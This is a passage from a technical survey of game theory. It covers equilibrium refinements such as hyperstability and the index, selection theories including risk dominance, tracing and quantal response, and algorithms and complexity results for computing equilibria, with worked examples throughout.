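Whether the component is robust depends on how the game is written. Hauk and Hurkens give player 2 a fourth strategy, a lottery that plays *l* with probability 61/81 and *c* with probability 20/81. Like the lottery in the entry game, it is redundant, because she could already mix *l* and *c* this way. The component disappears if she gets a small bonus for the lottery alone when player 1 stays out. If she chooses the lottery, T gives him a payoff of 5/81, so he enters. No other combination of strategies preserves the component, and the only equilibrium left is T with *l*.

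Kohlberg and Mertens defined a stricter concept, hyperstability. A closed set of equilibria is hyperstable if it survives small payoff changes in every equivalent version of the game and no smaller closed set within it does. Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson had shown that a component with a non-zero index always contains a hyperstable set. Hauk and Hurkens left open whether a component with index 0 could also survive small payoff changes in every equivalent game.

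Pahl and Pimienta proved that, for almost all payoffs in a two-player game tree with perfect recall, an equilibrium component is robust in every equivalent game exactly when its index is not 0. They later extended the result to any number of players. One can therefore check robustness across infinitely many equivalent games by calculating a single integer, the index. Govindan and Wilson conjecture that the result fails for some games with special ties.

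### Deriving stability from axioms

Kohlberg and Mertens had hoped to derive the right solution from basic principles, but did not feel ready to do so. Govindan and Wilson took up the task in their 2025 paper with three axioms for sets of equilibria:

- Every solution contains a quasi-perfect equilibrium.
- Solutions do not change if we add irrelevant dominated strategies.
- Solutions do not change if we add players whose choices are irrelevant to the original players.

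Much depends on what "irrelevant" means. Kohlberg and Mertens had considered the second axiom and rejected it because of an example. Player 1 has only one strategy. Player 2 gets 2 whether she goes left or right, but player 1 gets 3 if she goes left and 2 if she goes right. If player 1 gains a second strategy that always gives him 1, he will never use it. But if player 2 would get 1 from left and 0 from right against that strategy, right becomes weakly dominated for her, so a solution without dominated strategies must give him 3. A different useless strategy would make left weakly dominated instead, and he would get 2.

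Govindan and Wilson avoid the problem by adding a strategy only if it affects the other players' preferences in the same way as some existing strategy would. In the example, player 2 would have to get the same payoff from left and right against the new strategy. Whatever she believes about player 1, she then has no new reason to prefer either.

Govindan and Wilson prove that Mertens's stable sets satisfy all three axioms. In a generic game tree, any other solution concept that satisfies them must select sets that contain a stable set, so it can select only stable outcomes. Under a looser definition of irrelevance that ignores the effect on beliefs, the axioms lead instead to components with a non-zero index. They prefer stability because these components may include dominated strategies.

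Govindan and Wilson call checking the full definition of stability "a forbidding task". They suggest first eliminating dominated strategies and using forward induction, then testing the remaining outcomes against disturbances that make sense in the application.

### The index in the three-component game

None of this reduces the range of payoffs in the three-component game. To find a component's index, one can delete strategies that are strictly worse than the best response at every equilibrium in the component, because no player would use them after a small change in payoffs.

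- **ST component.** L and *a* are both strictly worse here. Without them, player 1 chooses between S and T, and player 2 between *c* and *d*. That game has only one equilibrium, so its index is +1.
- **L component.** Player 2 strictly prefers *a* to *b*. If we delete *b*, the L component is the only one left, because L pays player 1 11 and any stable mixture of S and T pays him 4. Its index is therefore +1.
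- **LST component.** The indices must add up to +1, so this one is −1.

All three indices are non-zero, so all three components pass the hyperstability test. *On Sustainable Equilibria* notes that a component with a non-zero index contains a stable set in Mertens's sense, so stability also does not rule out the payoff pairs (11, 3), (4, 7/3) and (4, 3/2). Forward induction cannot remove the ST component either, because player 2 cannot see a switch to L.

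Andrew McLennan has proposed keeping only equilibria with index +1, which would eliminate the LST component and its payoffs of 4 and 3/2. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) gives an axiomatic argument for a similar rule. It also cites the result that components with a negative index are unstable under every adjustment process in a broad class, which is consistent with the instability of the LST component. In games whose equilibria are all isolated and have index +1 or −1, the rule removes nearly half of them, because the positive ones outnumber the negative ones by one.

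The rule can also eliminate the equilibrium that forward induction selects. In another game from Hauk and Hurkens, player 1 can enter or stay out. Staying out gives him 3 and player 2 nothing.

| | Player 2: *l* | Player 2: *c* | Player 2: *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | 0, 7 |
| **Player 1: M** | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the only equilibrium after entry that pays him more than 3, he mixes T and M equally, she mixes *l* and *c* equally, and each gets 4. This equilibrium has index −1, like the mixed equilibrium in Nash's example, so staying out must have index +2. Both components are hyperstable, so hyperstability does not always agree with forward induction. Keeping only components with a positive index would select payoffs of 3 and 0 over payoffs of 4 and 4, and requiring an index of exactly +1 would rule out both components.

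### Disputes over forward induction and invariance

Van Damme's version of forward induction requires player 2 to believe that player 1 will play an equilibrium after entry, and that he entered because this equilibrium gives him more than staying out. Hauk and Hurkens argue that this is not always convincing when the equilibrium is mixed. In one of their examples, staying out gives him 37.5, and the only better equilibrium gives him 37⅔. In that equilibrium he mixes three moves equally, and all three of player 2's moves are best responses. Depending on which one she chooses, he gets 25, 22⅔ or 65⅓. Even if she correctly understands why he entered, she has no reason to choose the exact mixture that makes entry worthwhile.

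They would therefore apply the argument only where every best response by player 2 gives player 1 more than staying out. The game with payoffs of 4 and 4 meets this condition, since either *l* or *c* would give player 1 a payoff of 4, so the conflict with hyperstability remains.

The need for such sophisticated players may be less of a problem than it appears. Hauk and Hurkens also examined an evolutionary concept by Jeroen Swinkels, in which small groups of newcomers enter a population and survive if their strategy is a best response to the population they have joined. A set of equilibria is stable if surviving newcomers cannot move the population out of it. Hauk and Hurkens proved that staying out is unstable if the equilibrium player 1 prefers is stable by itself and every best response to it by player 2 pays player 1 more than staying out. This result applies to van Damme's game, where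 the population would end up with payoffs of 3 and 3 without players interpreting each other's intentions.

Another worry is that the result can depend on a move that nobody uses in equilibrium. Govindan and Wilson describe a game with two equilibrium components, one with payoffs (3, 6) and the other with payoffs (4, 3). Repeated elimination of dominated strategies leaves only the first. When they give player 1 one more move, the two equilibrium outcomes stay the same, but elimination now leaves only the second. The index of the first component changes from +1 to 0, and that of the second from 0 to +1. Govindan and Wilson take this as a reason to be careful about which moves count as irrelevant. A new move can change what players would infer from an unexpected move even if it doesn't change the equilibrium outcomes.

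Invariance is also disputed, and Selten did not accept it. Govindan and Wilson defend it on the grounds that a rational individual's decision should not depend on how the options are described. They acknowledge that the description does affect some people's decisions, which psychologists call a framing effect. In the entry game, a player 2 who ignores framing has to treat the original tree and the tree with the lottery as the same problem, even though only the tree with the lottery contains a subgame that she can solve without asking why player 1 entered.

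## Choosing between equilibria that survive refinement

Refinements based on small mistakes, forward induction and the index all leave at least two components in the three-component game, including one with payoffs of 11 and 3 and one with payoffs of 4 and 7/3. A player who has to choose a move needs another rule. Theories of equilibrium selection provide one by picking a single equilibrium in almost every game.

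### Higher payoffs or lower risk

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed the most ambitious of these theories in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). They used two criteria, which conflict in a game that Robert Aumann discussed in 1990.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Player 1: B** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players choosing A is a strict equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, so refinements based on small mistakes eliminate neither. Payoff dominance favours the equilibrium that gives every player more, which here is both choosing A. But A gives a player nothing if the other chooses B, whereas B always gives at least 7. A is therefore the better choice only for a player who thinks the other will choose A with probability above 7/8.

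Risk dominance accounts for this danger. In a two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, we multiply the two players' losses from switching alone at each equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. Here the product is 1 × 1 = 1 for A and 7 × 7 = 49 for B, so B risk-dominates A.

Harsanyi and Selten derived this rule from axioms, one of which is that the choice should depend only on the players' best responses. Suppose we subtract 8 from each player's payoff whenever the other player chooses A. Best responses don't change, because neither player can affect what the other does. But each player now gets 1 if both choose A, still gets 7 if both choose B, and gets 0 if they choose differently. Risk dominance still favours B, while payoff dominance has switched from A to B.

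Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless gave priority to payoff dominance, arguing that rational players would trust one another to choose an equilibrium that is better for all of them. Harsanyi later dropped payoff dominance and relied on risk dominance alone in *A New Theory of Equilibrium Selection for Games with Complete Information* (1995).

In Nash's example, payoff dominance does not select an equilibrium because the players prefer different ones. Risk dominance selects (*a*, α), because the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is 5 × 6 = 30 there and 3 × 2 = 6 at (*b*, β). Nash reported a tendency towards (*a*, α) as well.

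Both criteria favor the L component in the three-component game. Suppose player 1 considers only L and the mixture of S and T, and player 2 considers only *a* and *b*. The losses from switching alone are then 7 and 3 in the L component, and 1 and 5/3 in the ST component. The L component has the larger product of losses, 21 against 5/3, and it also gives both players higher payoffs.

### Following expectations from a prior

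Larger games rarely reduce to a comparison of two products, so Harsanyi and Selten used the linear tracing procedure. It starts from a prior, a shared set of initial expectations about what each player will do. Each player finds a best reply to the prior. The players then gradually shift weight from the prior to these replies, and change their replies whenever the new expectations make a different reply better. When the prior has no weight left, the players are making best replies to each other's actual strategies, so they are in equilibrium.

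The algorithm of von Stengel and colleagues follows the same path, and they illustrate it with the three-component game. In their prior, player 1 plays L with probability 3/10, and S and T with probability 7/20 each. Player 2 plays *c* with probability 1/3. They try two prior probabilities for *a*, 1/3 and 1/8, which lead to different components.

With either prior, player 1 expects player 2 to play *d* two times in three, so player 1's best reply at the start is S, with an expected payoff of 8. Player 2's best replies are *b* and *c*. Let *z* be the weight on the prior, with *z* = 1 at the start. While these remain the best replies, player 1 expects the following payoffs.

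| | Prior of 1/3 on *a* | Prior of 1/8 on *a* |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 3 + 8*z*/3 | 3 + *z* |
| **S** | 8*z* | 8*z* |
| **T** | 6 − 4*z* | 6 − 4*z* |

S becomes worse as *z* falls, because player 2 replies with *c*. The result depends on whether L or T matches S's payoff first.

With a prior of 1/8 on *a*, T's payoff catches up with S's at *z* = 1/2, where S and T both yield 4 and L yields 3.5. Player 1 shifts from S towards T until player 2 is indifferent between *c* and *d*. From then on, both players adjust their replies so that S and T continue to yield 4. L yields only 3 + *z*, so player 1 never wants to switch to it, and the path ends at the ST equilibrium, with payoffs of 4 and 7/3.

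With a prior of 1/3, L catches up first, at *z* = 9/16, and the path ends in the L component, with payoffs of 11 and 3. The threshold is a prior of 1/4, at which L, S and T all yield 4 when *z* = 1/2. If the rest of the prior stays the same, lowering the prior on *a* from 0.26 to 0.24 reduces player 1's payoff from 11 to 4.

### Why the weight on the prior may have to rise

The procedure requires a continuous path, so *z* cannot fall steadily all the way to the L component. At *z* = 9/16, L and S both yield a payoff of 4.5. If *z* kept falling, player 1 would switch to L, player 2 would respond with *a*, and expectations would jump.

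Player 1 therefore first shifts from S towards L while *z* stays at 9/16, until player 2 is indifferent between *a* and *b*. Player 2 then starts shifting from *b* to *a*, which makes L more attractive. Player 1 remains indifferent only if S becomes more attractive too. S benefits player 1 only when player 2 plays *d*, and only the prior gives *d* any probability, so the weight on the prior has to rise.

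The weight *z* rises to 60/77, or about 0.78, where player 1 has stopped replying with S. Player 2 then completes her switch to *a*, and *z* falls steadily to zero. For any weight between 9/16 and 60/77, three combinations of replies are stable: S with *b*, L with *a*, and a mixture of the two. The path has to double back because it passes through all three.

If the prior gives every move a positive probability, the final equilibrium is a perfect equilibrium of the payoff table, because the small weight left on the prior near the end of the path has the same effect as small mistakes. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and Dang, 2025) extends tracing to game trees with any number of players. It uses the sequence form, so the calculation doesn't have to list complete plans.

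### The path to the third equilibrium

Tracing from a prior never selects the LST equilibrium, because the path always ends at an equilibrium with a positive index. Von Stengel and colleagues reach LST by following other paths. For any given prior, the equilibria that tracing does not reach are joined in pairs by these paths, and each pair has opposite indices.

With a prior of 1/3 on *a*, tracing leads to the L component, so another path must join ST to LST. To follow it, one starts at the ST equilibrium with no weight on the prior and then increases the weight:

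1. S and T pay 4 throughout, while L pays 3 + 8*z*/3. L catches up when *z* reaches 3/8.
2. Player 1 shifts towards L until its total probability is 5/14, which makes player 2 indifferent between *a* and *b*.
3. The weight on the prior falls back to zero. As it does, player 2 chooses *a* more often herself, which keeps its total probability at 1/8. The path ends at LST, with payoffs of 4 and 3/2.

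### Where the prior comes from

Because the prior can decide the result, Harsanyi and Selten specify how to calculate it. To compare two equilibria, they suppose that each player believes the opponent will play the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. They treat every value of p as equally likely. The prior probability of a move is then the share of these values for which the move is a best response.

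In Aumann's game, A is a best response for only one eighth of the values, so the prior for A is 1/8. Both players reply with B and never have a reason to change. Comparing the L and ST components, with γ kept at 2/3, gives a prior of 7/8 on L and 9/14 on *a*. L and *a* are the best replies to this prior, so the path goes directly to the L component. In two-by-two games, this method gives the same answer as the product of losses.

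### Reducing noise to zero

One can also start with players who choose at random, rather than with a prior, and gradually make them more precise. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) describe the most common version, the logit rule, in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*. The probability of a move is proportional to e^(λ*u*), where *u* is its expected payoff and λ measures the player's precision. If λ is 0, all moves are equally likely. If there are two moves and one has an expected payoff 1 higher than the other, the player chooses it 73 per cent of the time when λ is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time when λ is 5.

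In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose in this noisy way and correctly anticipate how noisily the others choose. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (1995) showed that, for generic payoffs, the path that starts at λ = 0 leads to a single Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears. In Aumann's game, each player starts by choosing A half the time, so the expected payoff is 4.5 from A and 7.5 from B. Both players therefore shift towards B, and the path ends with both choosing B.

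McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, adapted quantal response equilibrium to game trees. In their agent quantal response equilibrium, a separate agent makes a noisy choice at each information set, based on the payoffs expected from that point on. As long as choices are noisy, play reaches every information set with positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines all beliefs. Turocy (2010), in *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria*, notes that if these equilibria converge as the noise goes to zero, their limit is a sequential equilibrium.

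In the three-component game, player 1's expected payoffs under random play are 7 from L, 6 from S and 3 from T. At player 2's *a*/*b* information set, L is four times as likely as S followed by chance going left, so her expected payoff is 2.4 from *a* and 2 from *b*. As λ rises, player 1 plays L more often and player 2 plays *a* more often. Each change makes the other more attractive, and the path ends in the L component.

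The logit path in the beer–quiche game selects the beer component. Suppose instead that it ended in the quiche component, where the receiver duels after beer with probability *b*, which is at least 1/2. A strong sender would lose 2*b* − 1 by having beer, and a weak one would lose 2*b* + 1. Mistakes with larger losses are rarer under the logit rule, so strong senders would have beer more often than weak ones. Nine in ten senders are strong, so the receiver would not want to duel after beer, which contradicts the assumption that *b* is at least 1/2.

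The intuitive criterion also rejects the quiche component, but the two approaches can disagree. Suppose a duel after beer gives a strong sender 0 instead of 1, and a weak sender 2 instead of 0. If everyone has quiche and the receiver would duel after beer, switching to beer lowers a strong sender's payoff by 2 and a weak sender's by only 1. The logit rule bases choices on these expected payoffs, so when λ is large, most of the few beer drinkers are weak. The duel is then justified, and the quiche component is a possible limit of noisy play. The intuitive criterion still rejects it because it uses the best payoff a sender could get from beer, which would be a gain for a strong sender but not for a weak one. McKelvey and Palfrey report that the two approaches also conflict in some signalling games that researchers have tested in the laboratory.

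### What the selection depends on

All these rules select the L component in the three-component game if the prior is the one Harsanyi and Selten would use. In other games, their selection can depend on details that do not affect the set of equilibria.

The equilibrium that the logit path leads to can depend on the unit in which a player's payoffs are measured. Suppose two players want to match, but player 1 gets 3 if both choose X and 1 if both choose Y, while player 2 gets 1 and 3 respectively. Doubling player 1's payoffs leaves his best responses unchanged, but it makes him react more strongly under the logit rule, and the path leads to X. If player 2's payoffs are doubled instead, the path leads to Y. Such changes don't affect risk dominance, because doubling one player's payoffs doubles both of the products it compares.

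The type of noise matters too. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok objected in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can explain any behaviour if the noise is unrestricted. Goeree and colleagues reply that the theory makes testable predictions if the payoff errors for different moves are independent and follow the same distribution. This condition answers the objection but doesn't single out the logit rule, because other rules also meet it.

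The starting probabilities don't have to be equal either. Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, build a logit path that can start from any strategies in which every move has positive probability. They also add small mistakes so that the final equilibrium is perfect for the payoff table. Being able to choose the starting point is useful for computation, but it brings back the question of where players' initial expectations come from.

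How one writes down the game can also change which equilibrium is selected. In Aumann's game, suppose each player has eight identical copies of A and one of B. Uniformly random play then chooses A eight times in nine, so the expected payoff is 8 from A and about 7.89 from B. The logit path now leads to A instead of B, although the players have no new options. A tracing procedure that starts with equal probabilities has the same problem.

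Grouping moves into complete plans can have a similar effect. In the beer–quiche game, if the sender plans before learning his type, the weak type's mistake is the less harmful one, as it was under properness, so the argument against the quiche component no longer works. The software described in Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria* uses separate agents by default when the game is a tree, but users can switch to complete plans. Kohlberg and Mertens would count this sensitivity as a defect, but McKelvey and Palfrey see it as an advantage because people play equivalent versions of a game differently.

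A selection rule also works only if the players share it. In Aumann's game, a player who follows Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory chooses A, and one who follows Harsanyi's 1995 theory chooses B. If they play each other, the first gets 0 and the second gets 8. Each could defend the choice as part of an equilibrium, but neither can infer from rationality alone which theory the other follows.

Players who agree on a theory of equilibrium selection may still be unable to compute the equilibrium it selects. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) proves that finding the equilibrium selected by linear tracing is PSPACE-complete. This task is therefore at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input.

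### Focal points, talk and convention

Players may instead coordinate using information that the game tree leaves out. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes focal points, options that stand out because of their names, positions or associations. Schelling asked people to name heads or tails and to imagine that they would win a prize if they matched a partner they could not communicate with. Of 42 people, 36 said heads, so two of them chosen at random would match about three times in four.

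A theory that ignores labels cannot explain how players coordinate on heads or tails, because the two options have identical payoffs. Harsanyi and Selten's theory has to treat them alike, so it selects the mixed equilibrium, in which players match only half the time. But a focal point depends on what the players have in common. People from different places may find different options obvious, and in a complicated game tree nothing may stand out.

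Aumann used his game to show the limits of a seemingly more direct solution, talking before the game. If player 1 promises to choose A but intends to choose B, he still wants player 2 to believe him, because he gets 8 if she chooses A and 7 if she chooses B. He would therefore make the same promise whatever he intended, so she learns nothing from it.

Talk is more convincing in the three-component game. If player 1 announces L and player 2 believes him, she plays *a*, and L gives him 11. He has no reason to break his word unless she plans to play *c* less than one time in twelve. If he intended to mix S and T, he would gain nothing by misleading her, because the mixture gives him 4 whether she plays *a* or *b*. In Nash's example, an announcement by one player is enough to settle which equilibrium they play, but each player would want to make it.

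Players can reach an equilibrium by convention, without talking or reasoning their way to it. David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that people follow a regular pattern because they expect others to follow it, often based on what others have done before. This fits Nash's idea of a population that learns from experience, and it explains why an equilibrium can last even if everyone would prefer another. For example, a population that has settled on the ST equilibrium would stay there because anyone who switched alone would do worse.

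## Computing all equilibria, the best-paying one, and what learning reaches

A rule that selects one equilibrium does not show what the players could have earned in the others. An analyst needs a complete list of equilibria to see that, and a computer can produce one for small two-player games. In larger games, people usually have to accept whichever equilibrium their software or learning algorithm reaches.

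### From corners to components

The equilibria of a two-player game form flat-sided pieces, so finding the corners of each piece is enough. Game Theory Explorer, the program by Savani and von Stengel, finds these corners using two best-response polyhedra, one for each player. Each polyhedron describes that player's mixed strategies together with the highest payoff the opponent can get against them.

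The threat game is small enough to solve by hand. If player 2 plans to answer B by playing *r* with probability ρ, player 1 gets 1 from T and 2ρ from B, so his best payoff is the larger of 1 and 2ρ. The graph of this maximum has corners at ρ = 0, 1/2 and 1. The corners of player 1's strategy set are playing T for certain and playing B for certain.

Each corner is labeled with the pure strategies the player does not use there and the opponent's best responses to it. Two corners form an equilibrium if they have all four labels between them, because every pure strategy is then either unused or a best response. If a label is missing, a player is using a strategy when a better one is available.

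| Player 2's corner and its labels | Player 1 plays T (labels B, *l*, *r*) | Player 1 plays B (labels T, *r*) |
|---|---|---|
| **ρ = 0** (T, *r*) | equilibrium | B and *l* missing |
| **ρ = 1/2** (T, B) | equilibrium | *l* missing |
| **ρ = 1** (B, *l*) | T missing | equilibrium |

Three of the six pairs pass the test, and these are called extreme equilibria. Player 1 plays T in two of them, so T also forms an equilibrium with any mixture of player 2's strategies in those two. These equilibria make up the segment with payoffs of 1 and 3. The third extreme equilibrium is the isolated point that gives each player 2.

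In larger games, the program links two strategies, one for each player, whenever they form an extreme equilibrium. Strategies connected through a chain of links belong to the same component. Within each component, the program searches for the largest groups in which every strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with every strategy of the other. The players can mix freely within such a group. Each segment of the earlier ring of equilibria is one such group.

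### Reading the output

For Bagwell's game without noise, the program lists four extreme equilibria. Player 2 has four complete plans. In the table, "*lr*" means she answers T with *l* and B with *r*.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | B | *lr* 1/2, *rr* 1/2 | 4, 4 |
| **2** | B | *rr* | 4, 4 |
| **3** | T | *lr* | 5, 2 |
| **4** | T | *ll* 1/2, *lr* 1/2 | 5, 2 |

The program numbers each player's strategies separately and prints the components as "{1} x {1, 2}" and "{2} x {3, 4}". The first means that player 1's strategy B forms an equilibrium with any mixture of player 2's first two strategies. A reader who saw only the four rows might think the game had four equilibria, but it has two segments of equilibria and two pairs of payoffs.

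The same method would list five extreme equilibria for the three-component game. Two are the ends of the L component, where γ is 1/12 or 1, and one is the ST equilibrium. The other two are the ends of the LST line in mixed strategies, and both describe the same behaviour.

### Larger trees

The number of corners typically grows exponentially with the number of strategies. In 2014, Savani and von Stengel put the practical limit at about 20 strategies per player. A player with only five information sets and two moves at each can have 32 strategies.

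Charles Audet, Slim Belhaiza and Pierre Hansen published a method in 2009 that lists all extreme equilibria from the sequence form instead of the payoff table. Game Theory Explorer uses a related method by Wan Huang. In an example from Savani and von Stengel, player 2 has 12 strategies even after merging those that differ only at decision points her own earlier moves rule out. Her mixed strategies therefore have 11 independent probabilities, but the sequence form needs only four. The running time is still exponential, but in this smaller number of probabilities. In the three-component game, the sequence form also removes the duplicate LST equilibrium, which leaves four extreme equilibria.

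*Equilibrium computation* lists the methods in Gambit, the other main software package. One program enumerates pure equilibria. Another finds all the extreme equilibria of a two-player game's payoff table, and Gambit can then print the convex sets that make up the full set of equilibria. Turocy wrote in about 2016 that a version using the sequence form was on its way, but the example in the documentation for version 16.6 still starts from a payoff table.

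For games with more players, Gambit has a program that solves a system of polynomial equations for every combination of strategies the players might use. By default, Gambit accepts a result if no player could gain more than 0.0001 by deviating.

These methods can fail on quite small games. Ganzfried (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, tried Gambit 16.4 on three-player Kuhn poker after removing obviously bad moves, which left 415 points in the tree. The polynomial program crashed. Only the program that follows the logit path found an equilibrium, and that program finds only one.

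### Finding one, finding the best

Checking whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium is easy, because it only requires computing each player's best response. Finding an equilibrium is harder. For two players, the problem is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, and each can be pictured as a huge network of separate paths. Given one end of a path, the task is to find any other end. Another end must exist, but the path may be exponentially long.

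The Lemke–Howson algorithm for payoff tables follows such a path. It starts from an artificial point that has all the labels, drops one label, and moves from corner to corner until it reaches one that has them all again. Von Stengel notes that dropping a different label may lead to a different equilibrium, but trying every label does not necessarily find them all. The algorithm is typically fast on random games, although Savani and von Stengel constructed games on which it takes exponentially many steps.

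Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of famously difficult puzzles. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later gave a proof that shows how different the payoffs can be. They start with a logical formula made up of clauses, such as "*x* is true or *y* is false", and ask whether any assignment of true and false to its *n* variables satisfies all the clauses. They then turn the formula into a game:

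- Each player can name a variable and a value for it. If both do so and don't contradict each other, each gets *n* − 1.
- A player can instead challenge a variable or a clause. This pays *n* if the other player has named a value that has nothing to do with that variable, or does not make that clause true. If the value does concern the variable or make the clause true, the challenger gets nothing.
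- Each player also has a default move. If both use it, each gets a tiny positive amount. It pays *n* − 1 against any other move, while every other move pays nothing against it.

Suppose one player names each value in a satisfying assignment with probability 1/*n*. A challenge then succeeds with probability at most (*n* − 1)/*n*, so its expected payoff is at most *n* − 1, and the other player has no reason to make it. Both players can therefore earn *n* − 1 in equilibrium. If no satisfying assignment exists, some challenge always has a higher payoff, and the only equilibrium is for both players to use the default move. Finding the equilibrium with the highest payoff, even approximately, would therefore reveal whether the formula has a satisfying assignment.

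The default equilibrium exists in either case and is trivial to find. A program can therefore correctly report an equilibrium in which both players earn almost nothing, while no one can quickly tell whether a far better one exists. Deciding whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium is also NP-hard. Savani and von Stengel point out that reaching the same equilibrium from many random starting points does not prove it is unique, though it may suggest that the equilibrium is a plausible way to play.

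### Pure equilibria without chance moves

*Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, by Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, shows how to list every pure equilibrium outcome of a two-player game with perfect recall and no chance moves, in time proportional to the size of the game tree.

An end point is such an outcome if each player has a plan that leads towards it and stops the other from getting more by deviating. In the entry game, the payoffs are 2 and 2 if player 1 stays out, 3 and 1 at L*l*, 1 and 3 at R*r*, and 0 and 0 otherwise.

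- **Staying out** passes. If player 2 plans *r*, player 1 can get at most 1 by entering. She has no chance to deviate, because she never moves.
- **L*l*** passes. Player 1 would get 2 by staying out and nothing from R, and player 2 would get nothing from *r*.
- **R*r*** fails, because player 1 would rather stay out.
- **L*r* and R*l*** fail, because player 2 would get more by changing her move.

The pure equilibria therefore pay either 2 and 2 or 3 and 1.

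The method is fast because it can ignore the deviating player's information sets. Without chance moves, two pure strategies produce a single path through the tree. With perfect recall, that path never passes through the same information set twice, so a player who knows the opponent's plan would gain nothing by seeing the moves. The algorithm must still account for the deterring player's information sets. At each one, it picks the move that limits the deviator most in the worst case across the decision points in that set.

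This argument fails when the game has chance moves, because different chance outcomes can then lead to different points in the same information set. A move that helps the deviating player after one outcome may lower their payoff too much after another. Blair and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a zero-sum game with chance moves has a pure equilibrium.

An analyst can thus report the full range of pure equilibrium payoffs in a tree without chance moves, but mixed equilibria may have payoffs outside that range. In Nash's example, the pure equilibria have payoffs (1, 2) and (2, 1), while each player expects −1/4 in the mixed equilibrium.

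Perfect recall matters even more, because without it a game may have no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes a footballer who chooses left or right twice before a penalty kick and has forgotten the first choice by the second. The shot works only if both choices match. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper dives that way and she wants to switch. If she chooses each side with equal probability, half her attempts fail because her two choices differ, so she would rather always choose one side.

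### A mediator who reveals one move at a time

A mediator can sometimes help players escape poor equilibria. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of complete plans at random and privately tells each player their own plan. In equilibrium, no player wants to disobey. *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) adapts the idea to game trees. Its mediator also draws all the moves in advance, but reveals each recommendation only when the player reaches the information set where it applies.

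For example, in a signalling game of the kind they study, a student is good or bad with equal probability, and only he knows which. He sends a professor one of two costless signals, X or Y, and she then accepts or refuses him.

| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Good student** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Bad student** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

Without a mediator, both types want to send whichever signal is more likely to get them accepted, so both are accepted with the same probability *p*. The professor's expected payoff is then 5*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − *p*. She can guarantee herself 6 by refusing everyone, so *p* must be 0. In every Nash equilibrium, the student's payoff is therefore 0 and the professor's is 6.

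Aumann's mediator cannot help, because it would tell the student his complete plan, including the signal to send if he is good. A bad student could then send that signal, so the argument above still applies and *p* is still 0.

If the mediator reveals moves one at a time, the signal can work as a password. The mediator tosses a coin to choose X or Y as the password and tells a good student to send it. The mediator recommends that the professor accept if she sees the password and refuse otherwise. For a bad student, the mediator chooses the signal with a second coin, so the student learns nothing about the password and sends it only half the time.

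Neither player gains by disobeying. When the professor sees the password, the student is good with probability 2/3, so accepting gives her 20/3, which is more than the 6 she gets from rejecting. When she sees the other signal, she knows he is bad, so she rejects him. A bad student expects 3 from either signal, and a good one is always accepted. The student's expected payoff is ½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = 3.5, and the professor's is ½ × 10 + ½ × 3 = 6.5.

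The problem of multiple payoffs returns because the payoffs depend on the choice of mediator. If, one time in three, the mediator tells the professor to accept either signal, a bad student gets in with probability 2/3. The professor is then just willing to follow the recommendation to accept, and the expected payoffs become 4 and 6.

In two-player trees with perfect recall and no chance moves, von Stengel and Forges describe all these equilibria with a number of linear constraints that is polynomial in the size of the tree. A linear programme can then find the highest total payoff, a task that is NP-hard for Nash equilibria. The constraints apply to the joint probabilities of pairs of move sequences, one for each player. Any numbers that satisfy them correspond to a lottery that a mediator could run, but they may not if the tree has chance moves, such as the draw of the student's type. Finding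 the best-paying equilibrium then becomes NP-hard, though Huang and von Stengel showed that a single equilibrium can still be found in polynomial time.

### What repeated self-play converges to

For very large games, the usual approach is to have programs play against themselves many times and adjust their strategies. A widely used method, counterfactual regret minimisation, adds up how much more each move at an information set would have earned than the strategy in use. These totals are called regrets, and the method chooses moves in proportion to their positive regrets. In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, the average strategies converge to an equilibrium.

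In other games, the method guarantees only that a player's average regret goes to zero, meaning that no fixed strategy would have earned noticeably more against what the others did. When this is true of every player, the record of joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Moves may be correlated even without a mediator, because the players have been reacting to each other.

The three-component game shows how far this can be from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the players spend half their rounds in the L component and half in the ST component, as if following the shared coin described earlier. Neither has any regret. But if each player then adopts his or her own average strategy, their choices become independent, as if they had tossed separate coins, and the result is not an equilibrium.

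Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the probabilities of moves in whatever direction currently raises the expected payoff. They too can fail to reach an equilibrium. Near the ST equilibrium, for example, the players' preferences form a cycle, which tends to keep the strategies of simple gradient learners circling the equilibrium.

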